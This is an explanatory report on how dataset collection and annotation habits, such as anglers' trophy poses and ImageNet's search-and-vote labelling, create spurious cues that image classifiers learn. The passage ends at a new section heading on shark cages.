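# How Photographers' and Annotators' Habits Become Features in Learned Concepts

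## Background: datasets, labels and learned features

Image classifiers, chatbots that accept pictures and other machine-learning models learn what a word refers to from examples. People made most of those examples for other purposes, as when an angler photographs a fish to show off the catch or a paid worker writes a sentence to finish a task. Their habits create regular patterns in the data, and a model can treat such a pattern as part of what the word means. For example, photographs of the tench, a large fish, tend to show someone holding it up like a trophy. Brendel and Bethge found in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) that one image classifier often recognised the species by human fingers against a greenish background.

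### From labelled pictures to logits

That classifier learned from ImageNet, a dataset of labelled web photographs first published in 2009. Its 1,000-class subset became the standard test for image classifiers. A classifier is a model that takes a picture and picks a class, which is one category on a fixed list, such as "tench" or "hummingbird". A label is the class that somebody has attached to a picture. The training set is the labelled pictures from which the model learns. Developers normally hold back other pictures, the test set, to measure how often the finished model is right.

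Training repeats a cycle many times, and Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* divides that cycle into two passes. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the software compares them with the labels to compute the loss, a number that measures the error. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works out whether to raise or lower each weight (an adjustable number in the network) to reduce the loss. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, the model goes through the whole training set in 20 rounds, then usually starts again. Training keeps changes that bring predictions closer to the labels, whether those changes draw on the fish or on another part of the picture.

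Between the pixels and the answer, the network computes a long list of intermediate quantities. The ones in the last layer before the output matter most here, and *Salient ImageNet* (2021) calls them neural features. (Google's glossary uses "feature" for a column of input data, such as temperature or humidity, which is a different thing.) Each feature takes a high value when the picture contains some pattern, and the classifier adds the features up to score each class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write the score of class k for a picture x as

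$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where φ_j(x) is the value of feature j, w_kj is the weight that class k puts on that feature, and b_k is a constant. This score is the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights in this sum and also the earlier layers that compute the features, so it shapes what the network detects as well as how much each detection counts.

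Suppose, using invented numbers, that the class "tench" has a weight of 3 on the feature for a fish's body and 2 on the feature for fingers. Each feature is 1 when the thing is in the picture and 0 when it is not, and the best competing class always scores 1. Adding the weighted features gives a score of 5 for a picture of a tench in somebody's hands and 3 for a tench alone in the water. A picture of hands with no fish scores 2, which is still higher than the competing class's score, so the model answers "tench". If those were the only two classes, softmax would give that answer a probability of about 73%.

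Real networks are less tidy than this, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Brendel and Bethge built a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches lie. They point out that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for "bike" in such a model than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the network still had the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet test pictures.

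A learned concept here is the set of inputs to which a model gives the same name, together with the features that determine which inputs get that name. Developers hope that this set matches the one people have in mind, but the training data cannot guarantee it. Bell and Wang (2024) note in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, then "cow-shaped" and "on a green background" describe the same training pictures, but a photograph of a cow in a desert fits only the first description.

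### Habits, cues and spurious features

This report distinguishes between habits, cues and features. A habit is a regular way of taking, choosing, labelling or writing the items that end up in a dataset. Habits leave cues in the data. A cue is anything in an input that helps to predict the answer, whether or not it belongs to the thing named. A feature is what the model has learned to detect and use. For example, holding up a fish for a photo is a habit, and the visible fingers are a cue. The fingers become a feature only if the network gives weight to them when scoring "tench".

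A dataset can contain a cue that no model uses. In *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding cues in text, an attribute correlates with a label when the label's probability given the attribute differs from the label's overall probability in the training data. The trained model may rely on only some of these attributes, so the method first looks for correlations in the data and then separately checks which ones the model depends on.

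Neuhaus and colleagues use two sets of images to define correlated, spurious and harmful spurious features. For example, people often photograph hummingbirds at bird feeders. Let C be all the images that contain a hummingbird, and S all the images that contain a feeder. The sets overlap in pictures of a hummingbird at a feeder. C also includes hummingbirds at wild flowers or in flight, with no feeder in sight, and S also includes empty feeders and feeders with other visitors. The feeder is a correlated feature for "hummingbird" when it often appears with the bird but also appears without it. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of the class. It is a harmful spurious feature if a feeder alone, with no hummingbird in the picture, is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird".

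The last step excludes some uses of context. People use context too, and it may be reasonable for a model to become somewhat more confident about a blurred bird because it hovers at a feeder. In the invented numbers above, fingers would stop being harmful if their weight dropped from 2 to 0.5, because hands without a fish would then score higher for the competing class. Fingers would still add to the score of every held fish.

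Harm takes two forms in this scheme. In a class extension, the model applies the class name to everything in C and also to the rest of S, so it labels empty feeders as hummingbirds. This need not lower test accuracy if the test set contains no empty feeders. In the other form, two classes share a cue that is more common in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training images, so a classifier may call a fountain a fireboat. This error lowers test accuracy because fountains are also a class in the test set.

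The opposite of a spurious feature is a core feature, one that belongs to the thing named. *Salient ImageNet* describes core attributes as those that are always part of the object's definition. For a bird and a feeder nobody will quarrel over which is which, but the word "spurious" itself is less settled. In statistics it means that a correlation is not causal, and by that standard a good deal of useful prediction is spurious. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine-learning literature and found researchers judging correlations on other grounds:

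- whether they are relevant to the task
- whether they hold up on new data
- whether a person would use them
- whether they do social harm

The definition by sets leaves this judgement to whoever decides what counts as the object. With that definition, though, an experiment can then show what the model does with the cue.

### Two tests

Any picture either contains the object or does not, and either contains the cue or does not. That gives four groups.

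| | Feeder in the picture | No feeder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hummingbird in the picture** | the usual training photograph | cue-absent test |
| **No hummingbird** | cue-only test | baseline |

The cue-only test checks whether a cue triggers the class when the object is missing. The cue-absent test checks whether the model still recognises the object without the cue. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had GPT-4 propose up to 32 likely cues for each object and used an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly each cue appeared. They then asked the models whether the object was in the picture, using three different wordings of the question. They measured the cue-absent result as the drop in correct "yes" answers from photographs with the cue to photographs without it, and the cue-only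 result as the rise in false "yes" answers when the cue is present but the object is not.

A model can miss an object in an unusual place and also report one that is absent from its usual place. Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one.

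The same model can also fail one test and pass the other. It lost 18.7 points on great white sharks when there were no other fish in the picture. Yet none of the proposed cues, including fish, made it more likely to report a shark that wasn't there, even though the comparison pictures came from classes that included tench, sturgeon and gar. LLaVA 1.6, another 2024 model, showed the opposite pattern with hummingbirds. It lost at most 6.7 points when any one cue was missing, but flower petals without a bird raised its false "yes" answers by 32.7 points.

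This can happen because the classifier adds features together. With weights of 3 for the fish's body and 2 for fingers, the imaginary tench classifier recognises a fish in the water and passes the cue-absent test, but it also classifies bare hands as a tench and fails the cue-only test. If both weights are 0.8 instead and the competing class still scores 1, neither feature outscores it alone, but together they reach 1.6. The classifier then no longer mistakes bare hands for a tench, but it misses every tench that nobody is holding, so it passes the cue-only test and fails the cue-absent test.

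The problem persists in newer models. Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5, released in February 2026, on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The model recognised 96.9% of objects with the cue and 86.4% without it, and its false "yes" answers rose from 0.3% to 6.8% when the cue appeared without the object. These averages use the most damaging cue found for each object, so they describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

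Tests of how much models rely on backgrounds can give different results depending on how the test pictures are made. Early tests separated objects from their backgrounds. *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016) reported that people did better than neural networks when both saw only the object, but worse when both saw only the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pasted the objects onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. For about 35% of the test pictures, the model was right about the original but wrong once the object had a random background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) still uses cut-out objects, placing them on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds.

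Neuhaus and colleagues object that editing introduces artefacts. Blacking out only the object leaves its outline visible, and blacking out a whole rectangle hides much of the scene. Hosseini and colleagues had a similar problem when they deleted the parts of COCO photographs that showed the object. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the edited pictures rich in the cue, compared with 13.5% of real photographs without the object. Hosseini and colleagues suspect this was because the edited images were unlike those the model was trained on.

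Real photographs avoid this, and many are available. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched automatically for pictures in which three vision-language models report an absent object, and collected about 950,000 across 380 kinds of object. But real photographs differ in more than the cue. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or worse lit than one in the street. Someone also has to check that the object is absent. Hosseini and colleagues dropped three COCO classes from the cue-only test because those objects are often unlabelled in the dataset.

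The cue-only test checks whether the cue is sufficient for the model's answer, and the cue-absent test checks whether it is necessary. Measures of sufficiency and necessity vary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the necessity of a factor as the share of cases with a given answer in which the factor is present. By that measure, a feeder could look necessary only because most of the hummingbird photographs include one. The cue-absent test avoids this problem by checking the model's answer when the feeder is missing.

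Removing a cue from text can change the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) illustrates this with the word "not" in the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. "The dog is not asleep" contradicts "The dog is asleep", but without "not" the contradiction disappears, so a model that changes its answer is correct. Yet "not" doesn't prove a contradiction, since "The dog is not awake" agrees with "The dog is asleep". A hummingbird is still a hummingbird without the feeder, so failing the cue-absent test there is an error. With text, the tester has to check that the right answer has stayed the same before counting a changed answer as an error.

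### From a purpose to a mistake

Many people who catch a tench hold it up to the camera to prove the catch, so fingers appear regularly across thousands of photographs of the fish. Dataset builders collect these photographs from the web by searching for the fish's name, and an annotator, a person who labels items for the dataset, confirms that each one shows a tench. The label is correct, but it applies to the whole picture and does not distinguish the fish from the hands.

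Fingers help predict the label during training, so the network may give them weight. Test pictures from the same source also show fingers, so the model scores well. The mistake appears later, when someone gives the model a picture of a tench under water or a hand with no fish.

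## How web photographs became labelled datasets

ImageNet collected its photographs from the web and paid workers to check them. Both steps favoured some kinds of photograph over others, so a photographer's habit reached the training set only if pictures showing it passed both.

### Nouns, search queries and candidate pictures

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) started from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. A husky is a working dog, which is a dog, which is a canine. WordNet has about 80,000 sets of nouns, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them. The 2009 version had 3.2 million pictures covering 5,247 of the sets.

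About 20% of the classes ended up with hardly any pictures, either because the web had few photographs of the thing (the vespertilian bat) or because the concept is hard to show in a photograph (a two-year-old horse). The later 1,000-class subset has at least 732 training pictures in every class, so it leans towards things that people often photograph.

For each noun, the team sent its synonyms to several search engines. A project poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Only about 10% of image search results at the time were accurate, so the team needed many candidates for each class. An engine would return a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they created more queries by adding words from higher up the hierarchy, which turned "whippet" into "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and by translating the queries into Chinese, Spanish,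 Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates within each class, they had an average of over 10,000 candidates per class, or roughly 1,000 usable pictures at 10% accuracy.

To become a candidate, a picture had to be findable by name. Search engines of that period relied heavily on the words around an image, so a picture posted to show a tench had a good chance of being found, while a lake photograph with a tench in the corner and no mention of the fish on the page had almost none. The candidates were therefore likely to be typical, well-framed pictures with the named thing as the subject.

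The measurements partly support this. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture in an average class of the 1,000-class subset, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an earlier benchmark with 20 classes. Some of this gap comes from the choice of classes, since a T-shirt or a spider's web tends to fill the frame whoever takes the picture, and the 537 ImageNet classes with the smallest objects also average 24.1%. I find it more telling that when the same team later wanted crowded scenes for a different task, they discarded existing pictures in which the object took up more than half the image and searched Flickr for "kitchenette", "Australian zoo" or two animals at once, as in "tiger lion".

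ImageNet was still more varied than earlier datasets. Deng and colleagues averaged all the pictures in a class into a single image and measured its file size, reasoning that similar pictures give a sharper average and a larger file. For four animals, including the elephant and the platypus, ImageNet's averages were blurrier than those of Caltech101, an older dataset. This test would detect a class in which every okapi stands in the same spot facing left, but it would miss fingers that appear in most photographs of a fish if they are in a different place each time.

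### The workers' question and the agreement rule

The candidate pictures then went to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a set of pictures with the definition of one class and a link to its Wikipedia article, and marked the pictures that contained the object. They were instructed to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. The search query had already set the label, and workers could only confirm or reject it.

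Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the class. For every class, at least ten workers first voted on a random sample of pictures. The team used these votes to estimate how likely a picture was to show the class, given any combination of yes and no votes. After one yes vote, the estimated probability was 85% for "cat" but only 69% for "Burmese cat". Two yes votes raised the figures to 97% and 83%, and three to 99% and 90%. The team then collected votes on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. At a 95% level, for example, two yes votes would have been enough for "cat", but three would not have been enough for "Burmese cat".

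This rule kept the pictures that workers agreed on. A photograph that half the workers were unsure about got mixed votes and was unlikely to be included, even if it did show the object. Workers went through many pictures for little money, so the rule also favoured pictures they could judge at a glance.

For the yearly ImageNet competition, Russakovsky and colleagues chose 1,000 classes, none of which contains another. In the version used since 2012, 120 of the classes are dog breeds, and there are 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. Researchers mostly test on the validation pictures because the labels of the official test set are secret. The labels looked excellent when the team checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found five errors, which agrees with the 99.7% precision that Deng and colleagues had measured for ImageNet as a whole.

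### Selection frequency and measured accuracy

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated ImageNet's procedure to see whether classifiers would do as well on new pictures. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with instructions modelled on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Every grid also contained at least six pictures from the original validation set, so the team could measure their selection frequency too, which averaged 0.71.

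From the same pool of candidates they then built three test sets, each with ten pictures per class.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the frequencies of the original pictures | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| From all pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

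The team reviewed all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain the differences. The 14-point gap between the top and bottom rows is larger than the full range of accuracy among the networks they tested that came after AlexNet, the 2012 model that began the deep-learning boom in image recognition. A dataset builder who is slightly stricter about agreement can therefore change the scores as much as several years of research did.

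The first row is surprising because pictures matched to the originals should have been about as easy to classify. The models ranked nearly the same on both sets, and each point of accuracy gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had overfitted the models to the old test pictures, as some suspected, gains on the new set would normally have been smaller than gains on the old one.

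Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many workers in general would select a picture. If seven out of ten select a picture from a pool of mostly poor search results, its score is probably higher by chance than it should be. This is less likely for a picture from ImageNet, which has already passed one round of voting. Matching new pictures to ImageNet's on their measured scores therefore fills the new set with harder ones. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

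The correction strengthens the link between agreement and accuracy, but it doesn't explain why models do best on the pictures that workers most readily confirm. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible reasons, though they did not test these. A picture may be easy for a model because the object is large and clear or because it appears in its usual surroundings, and we can't tell which from selection frequency.

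### What the workers could not correct

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call the question put to annotators somewhat leading, since it names an answer and gives no alternatives. An annotator who sees a terrier and reads the definition of a Norfolk terrier will probably say yes, unaware that the list of classes has two dozen kinds of terrier.

To measure the effect, they took 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. For each picture they gathered the top five guesses of ten different models and added the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 possible labels. Workers first judged every label on its own, as in the original task. For nearly 40% of the pictures, they selected some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when they saw a single object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for it. A second group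 of workers then saw the most popular labels side by side, and had to pick one for each object and say which object was the main one. With the alternatives in view, they settled on far fewer labels. (The rival labels came from models' guesses, so they were unusually tempting. A random wrong label would have fooled fewer people.)

If workers accept most plausible labels, a picture's label depends largely on which search returned it. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that workers could not tell apart but that models separated well, probably because the two searches had returned different kinds of photograph. For other pairs, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", the searches seem to have returned much the same pictures, and no model did much better than chance. Duplicates show the same weakness. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, a 2024 review of relabelling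 studies, describes groups of identical pictures in which every copy has a different label. The builders had removed duplicates only within a class, so two searches could return the same photograph and workers could accept it under both labels.

Pictures with several objects cause a different problem. More than a fifth of the sample, 2,156 pictures, contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose something other than the labelled object as the main one. Yet models predicted the official label for these pictures much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, where the label is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to see a soldier in military uniform, but models predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the models have learned that uniforms often appear in pictures from the helmet class,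 while helmets seldom appear in pictures from the uniform class.

That would be a cue left by the search query, since searches for "pickelhaube" returned pictures of soldiers. The evidence is indirect, though, because the helmet is also in the picture, and a model could reach the same answer by giving a distinctive object more weight than a common one. A cue-only test, using a picture of a soldier in uniform without the helmet, would distinguish between these explanations.

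In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague published new labels for all 50,000 validation pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators in-house, gave them related classes together and let them see models' suggestions. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. In 8.3% of the pictures, something from the class list is present but the original label is not among the new ones, and another 3.8% contain nothing from the list. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to show a sidewinder, a similar-looking American snake, after the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

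This is far from 99.7% precision. In the early checks, people judged whether a label looked correct, while the Prague team chose which of the 1,000 classes fitted best and revised the class definitions as they went. They also found more than one class in 33.3% of the pictures, compared with 11% to 21.6% in earlier studies. That figure depends on how hard annotators look. The team first tried to label every visible object, but later stopped labelling those only a few dozen pixels wide.

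Researchers can also use the new labels to check whether models have learned the old labels' conventions. On single-class pictures where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 96.9% and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. Where the labels disagree, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. This pattern would be expected if EVA-02 had learned the old conventions along with the objects. But the annotators saw suggestions from models similar to GPT-5.4 during the final checks, which may have biased the new labels in its favour. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported a compatible result with its own set of new labels, on which recent classifiers had improved much less than on the original ones.

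### Dataset archaeology

In *Excavating AI*, Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen (2019) carry out what they call an archaeology of datasets, examining the pictures, categories and labels for what the people who assembled them took for granted. In ImageNet's branch for people, they found classes such as "kleptomaniac" and "loser", and a child in sunglasses filed under "failure". The collection procedure explains how this could happen. WordNet contains insults because English does, search engines return something for almost any noun, and the workers' task was to confirm a label, with no place to object that a photograph cannot show whether someone is a failure.

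*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) examines what ImageNet's makers wrote about the project. It finds a recurring belief that more data is better and that meaning can be computed from it, and argues that the makers' accounts largely obscure the workers' labour. *On the Data Set's Ruins* (Nicolas Malevé, 2020) comes closest to the subject of photographic habits. It describes workers who earn a few cents for judging pictures at great speed, and argues that computer-vision researchers overlook both these workers and photography itself, treating a photograph as if it were simply the thing it shows. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) uses both reading and counting to examine several versions of the dataset. It documents duplicates, wrong pictures, dehumanising content and a lack of consent from the people shown.

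Studying how a dataset was made can establish where the pictures came from, who labelled them under what instructions, and which regularities to expect. It is often the only way to learn why a cue is in the data, but it can't show that a model uses the cue. For example, ImageNet's branch for people includes the class "loser", but standard ImageNet classifiers train on a 1,000-class subset with only three classes of people (scuba diver, groom and baseball player), so they never trained on "loser" as a class.

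### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a machine could learn to recognise the marks that collection leaves on a dataset. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, they trained a simple classifier on pictures from 12 popular datasets to identify which dataset a new picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The classifier could not have beaten chance if all 12 datasets had been fair samples of the same visual world.

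Torralba and Efros also named the likely causes, which *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) summarises. Capture bias comes from the camera and the collector's preferences for certain viewpoints and lighting. Label bias arises because categories are vague, so different people give similar pictures different names. Negative bias comes from the other categories in a collection, because a classifier learns to distinguish each class from those others.

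Dataset builders responded with much larger collections, but it became easier to tell which dataset a picture came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to do this using a million pictures from each of three web datasets: YFCC (100 million Flickr pictures), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from a general crawl of the web). Its accuracy on new pictures was 84.7%, compared with 33.3% by chance. They then tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six, and accuracy exceeded 80% in 16 of them. As a control, they split YFCC at random into three fake datasets, and the network did no better than chance on new pictures.

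People find the task hard. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, even though they could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked. When asked how they decided, they mentioned people and scenery for YFCC, and white backgrounds and products for DataComp.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated what information in an image reveals which dataset it came from. They converted the images into forms that each keep only one kind of information and trained a new network on each form.

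| What the network received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The original picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| A map of estimated distances from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of object types, without texture | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| Labelled boxes around the objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour alone | 48.5% |

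Almost every property of the pictures helps tell the datasets apart, including brightness, since YFCC's pictures are darker than the rest. Zeng and colleagues connect the differences in content to how each dataset was made. Flickr users upload landscapes, outings and social events, so YFCC is full of outdoor scenes, and traffic lights and clock towers are among the objects that best distinguish it. Web pages carry advertisements and graphics, which appear in CC and DataComp. DataComp also has the fewest kinds of object per picture, probably because its makers kept pictures resembling those in ImageNet. If so, ImageNet's tendency to show a single well-framed object has carried over to a dataset about a hundred times its size.

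Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that much of the accuracy does not come from the images' content. Liu and He had found that a tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4%, far above the human average, which would be strange if the task required understanding the scene. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the datasets differ in image size. Researchers usually resize every picture to one standard size before giving it to a network, and resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

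To test this, they made meaningless textures and fed them to networks trained on the guessing task. Of 1,000 textures that started at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the textures started at 640 by 640 pixels, the networks assigned about half to CC, where that size is common. They also trained networks on only the detail that resizing destroys, and accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%.

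They then measured content another way. A pretrained network turned each picture into a list of features, and an algorithm used these to sort the pictures into three groups, without information about which dataset each came from. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time. Where they did match, the content was consistent with what others had seen: people, interiors and clothing in CC, product shots in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC.

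The objection holds for the headline figure, but 47% is probably too low an estimate for content. Sorting without labels finds only the largest differences between pictures, which may not be the ones that separate the datasets. The written descriptions in Zeng and colleagues' experiment are better evidence because they contain no pixels and so no direct traces of resizing. They were still enough to identify the source dataset about two times in three.

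Training a network to name datasets rewards it for using such marks, whereas a classifier trained to name objects may not need them. Some of what distinguishes one collection from another does also help to tell objects apart. Liu and He took networks trained only to name datasets, froze them, and trained a single new layer on top to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy reached 34.8% when the network had been trained on six datasets, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 76.7% for one trained by a standard method that uses no labels.

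## Trophy poses, shark cages and bird feeders

Anglers pose with their catch. Divers often photograph white sharks from inside a cage, so parts of the cage get into the picture. Birdwatchers wait for hummingbirds at a feeder because the birds keep coming back to it. Nicolas Malevé has observed that ImageNet shows trout as trophies and lobsters as food. In all these cases, the photograph records both what the animal looks like and what somebody wanted with it.

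Researchers have used several methods to show that trained classifiers pick up on the hands, the cage and the feeder. Some of their findings concern the cue-only test and others the cue-absent test, and the two tests give different results for the tench.

### Why fingers scored highest for "tench"

Brendel and Bethge designed their patch-scoring network, BagNet, so that they could trace each answer back to parts of the picture. An ordinary network combines information from the whole picture before it scores the classes, which makes it hard to say how much the fingers contributed. BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch of 33 by 33 pixels, without access to the rest of the picture. A weighted sum of those features gives the patch a score for every class, and the logit is the average of the patch scores:

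$$f_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\Big(\langle w_k, \phi(x_p)\rangle + b_k\Big)$$

Here x_p is one of the N patches, φ(x_p) is its list of features, and w_k holds the weights of class k. A patch of fingertips gets the same score whether or not a fish is beside it, so its share of the logit is known exactly.

Brendel and Bethge ran the network over all the ImageNet validation pictures and collected the highest-scoring patches for each class, some from pictures with that label and some from pictures with a different one. The top patches for tench often showed fingers in front of something green. Those for book jackets showed lettering, so T-shirts and websites with text also scored highly. Those for grooms showed the place where the suit meets the neck, which doesn't distinguish a groom from any other man in a suit.

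Brendel and Bethge attributed the model's use of fingers to the trophy pose. Patch size probably contributed too. A patch covers about 2% of the picture, and a tench held up to the camera is much larger, so most patches on the fish contain only olive-green flank. Fingertips fit inside a patch and look much the same from one photograph to the next.

The ranking includes only the highest-scoring patches, though, while the logit averages over all of them, so many patches of scales with middling scores can contribute more to it than a few patches of fingers. The experiment therefore shows that fingers count as strong evidence for "tench", but not that they supply most of a typical tench photograph's score. It is close to a cue-only test, since the patch contains no fish. But a whole photograph of somebody's hands also contains patches that score highly for other classes, and one of those classes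 might get a higher logit.

Standard networks seem to rely on many of the same image regions as BagNet. Brendel and Bethge masked the parts of each picture that mattered most to BagNet and measured how far the confidence of four standard networks fell. This lowered confidence more than masking parts chosen by several popular methods that analyse the standard network directly. Confidence fell most in the older VGG-16 and less in the deeper networks, so it is less certain that the finger result applies to the deeper ones.

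The blog AI Weirdness retells the story and adds pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. BigGAN's tench images mostly show men with many pink fingers holding something green and speckled that has no clear head or tail. Its microphone images mostly show stage lighting and human figures, often with no microphone. These pictures are good evidence that the cue is common in the training set, but they don't show what a classifier does with it, because a generator has to imitate whole photographs and would draw the hands even if no classifier used them. The blog also suggests that the network in the original finding takes the fingers for part of the fish. That goes too far, because BagNet only adds up evidence and can't represent one thing as part of another.

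### Changing a picture until it counts as a tench

A visual counterfactual is a picture that somebody has altered just enough to change the classifier's answer. The alterations can then reveal what the classifier responds to. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, start from a photograph x₀, choose a target class k, and search nearby pictures for the one to which the classifier gives the highest probability of k:

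$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \log \hat{p}(k \mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_i |x_i - x_{0,i}|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5} \le \epsilon$$

The sum runs over all the pixel values, which must also stay within the range of a valid image, and ε limits the total change. The exponent determines how the search distributes that change. An exponent of 2 penalizes large changes to single pixels heavily, so the search makes small changes everywhere, including in the background. With an exponent of 1, it changes a few pixels drastically and leaves specks of unnatural colour. Boreiko and colleagues chose 1.5, which kept most changes on or near the object. Eighteen machine-learning researchers compared the results and judged that the altered pictures contained meaningful features of the target class 63% of the time with an exponent of 1.5, compared with 38% for an exponent of 1.

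This search fails on an ordinary classifier because it finds faint noise that pushes the probability close to 100% while the picture looks unchanged to a person. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used an adversarially robust network, which is trained on pictures with such noise added until the noise mostly stops affecting its answers. To change that network's answer, the search has to change the picture visibly. The robust network is less accurate, classifying 57.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary network of the same design.

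When the target was "tench", some of the altered pictures developed human fingers, and some developed faces. The search had no instruction to add parts of a person, but it kept them because they raised the score. Faces had not appeared in the BagNet result, and they suggest that the network had learned to use the angler as evidence, not only the fingertips. The search could also add fish-like features to the same picture, so the result shows that hands and faces help to produce the answer "tench", but not that they are enough.

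### Tench that nobody is holding

If a classifier needs the hands, it should do worse on a tench that nobody is holding. Hohman and colleagues had concluded in 2019, from a visualisation tool called Summit, that an ImageNet classifier relied on hands to detect the fish. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, checked what follows from that claim. They arranged the tench training pictures on a flat map, with pictures that the network represents similarly placed close together, and coloured each point by the network's confidence. Pictures of fish in nets did about as well as pictures of fish in hands. The drop came in a group of underwater photographs. (The map also turned up a group of mislabelled pictures, for which the average confidence was 10%.)

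Plumb and colleagues then collected new photographs from Google Images, 40 each of tench being held, in nets and underwater. The classifier recognised all 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those underwater. It therefore passes this cue-absent test. Without the hand, it was almost as accurate on fish in nets and still usually right on fish underwater.

The samples are small. If the classifier were equally good at fish in nets and fish under water, a gap as large as 39 to 35 would still turn up about one time in five. For the gap between held and underwater fish, the chance is about one in twenty. It is safer to conclude that the missing hand does little harm than that the water does a lot.

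A photograph of a fish in a net is still an angler's photograph, because someone has just caught the fish and it is out of the water, close to the camera and in daylight. The net pictures remove the hand but keep the rest of the trophy scene, whereas the underwater pictures change the light, colours, angle and sharpness all at once. Separating these factors would need something like an aquarium photograph with good light and no angling gear.

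The test also used only pictures with a fish, so it cannot show whether hands alone would trigger the answer, as they did in the imaginary tench classifier.

### Cage bars for "white shark"

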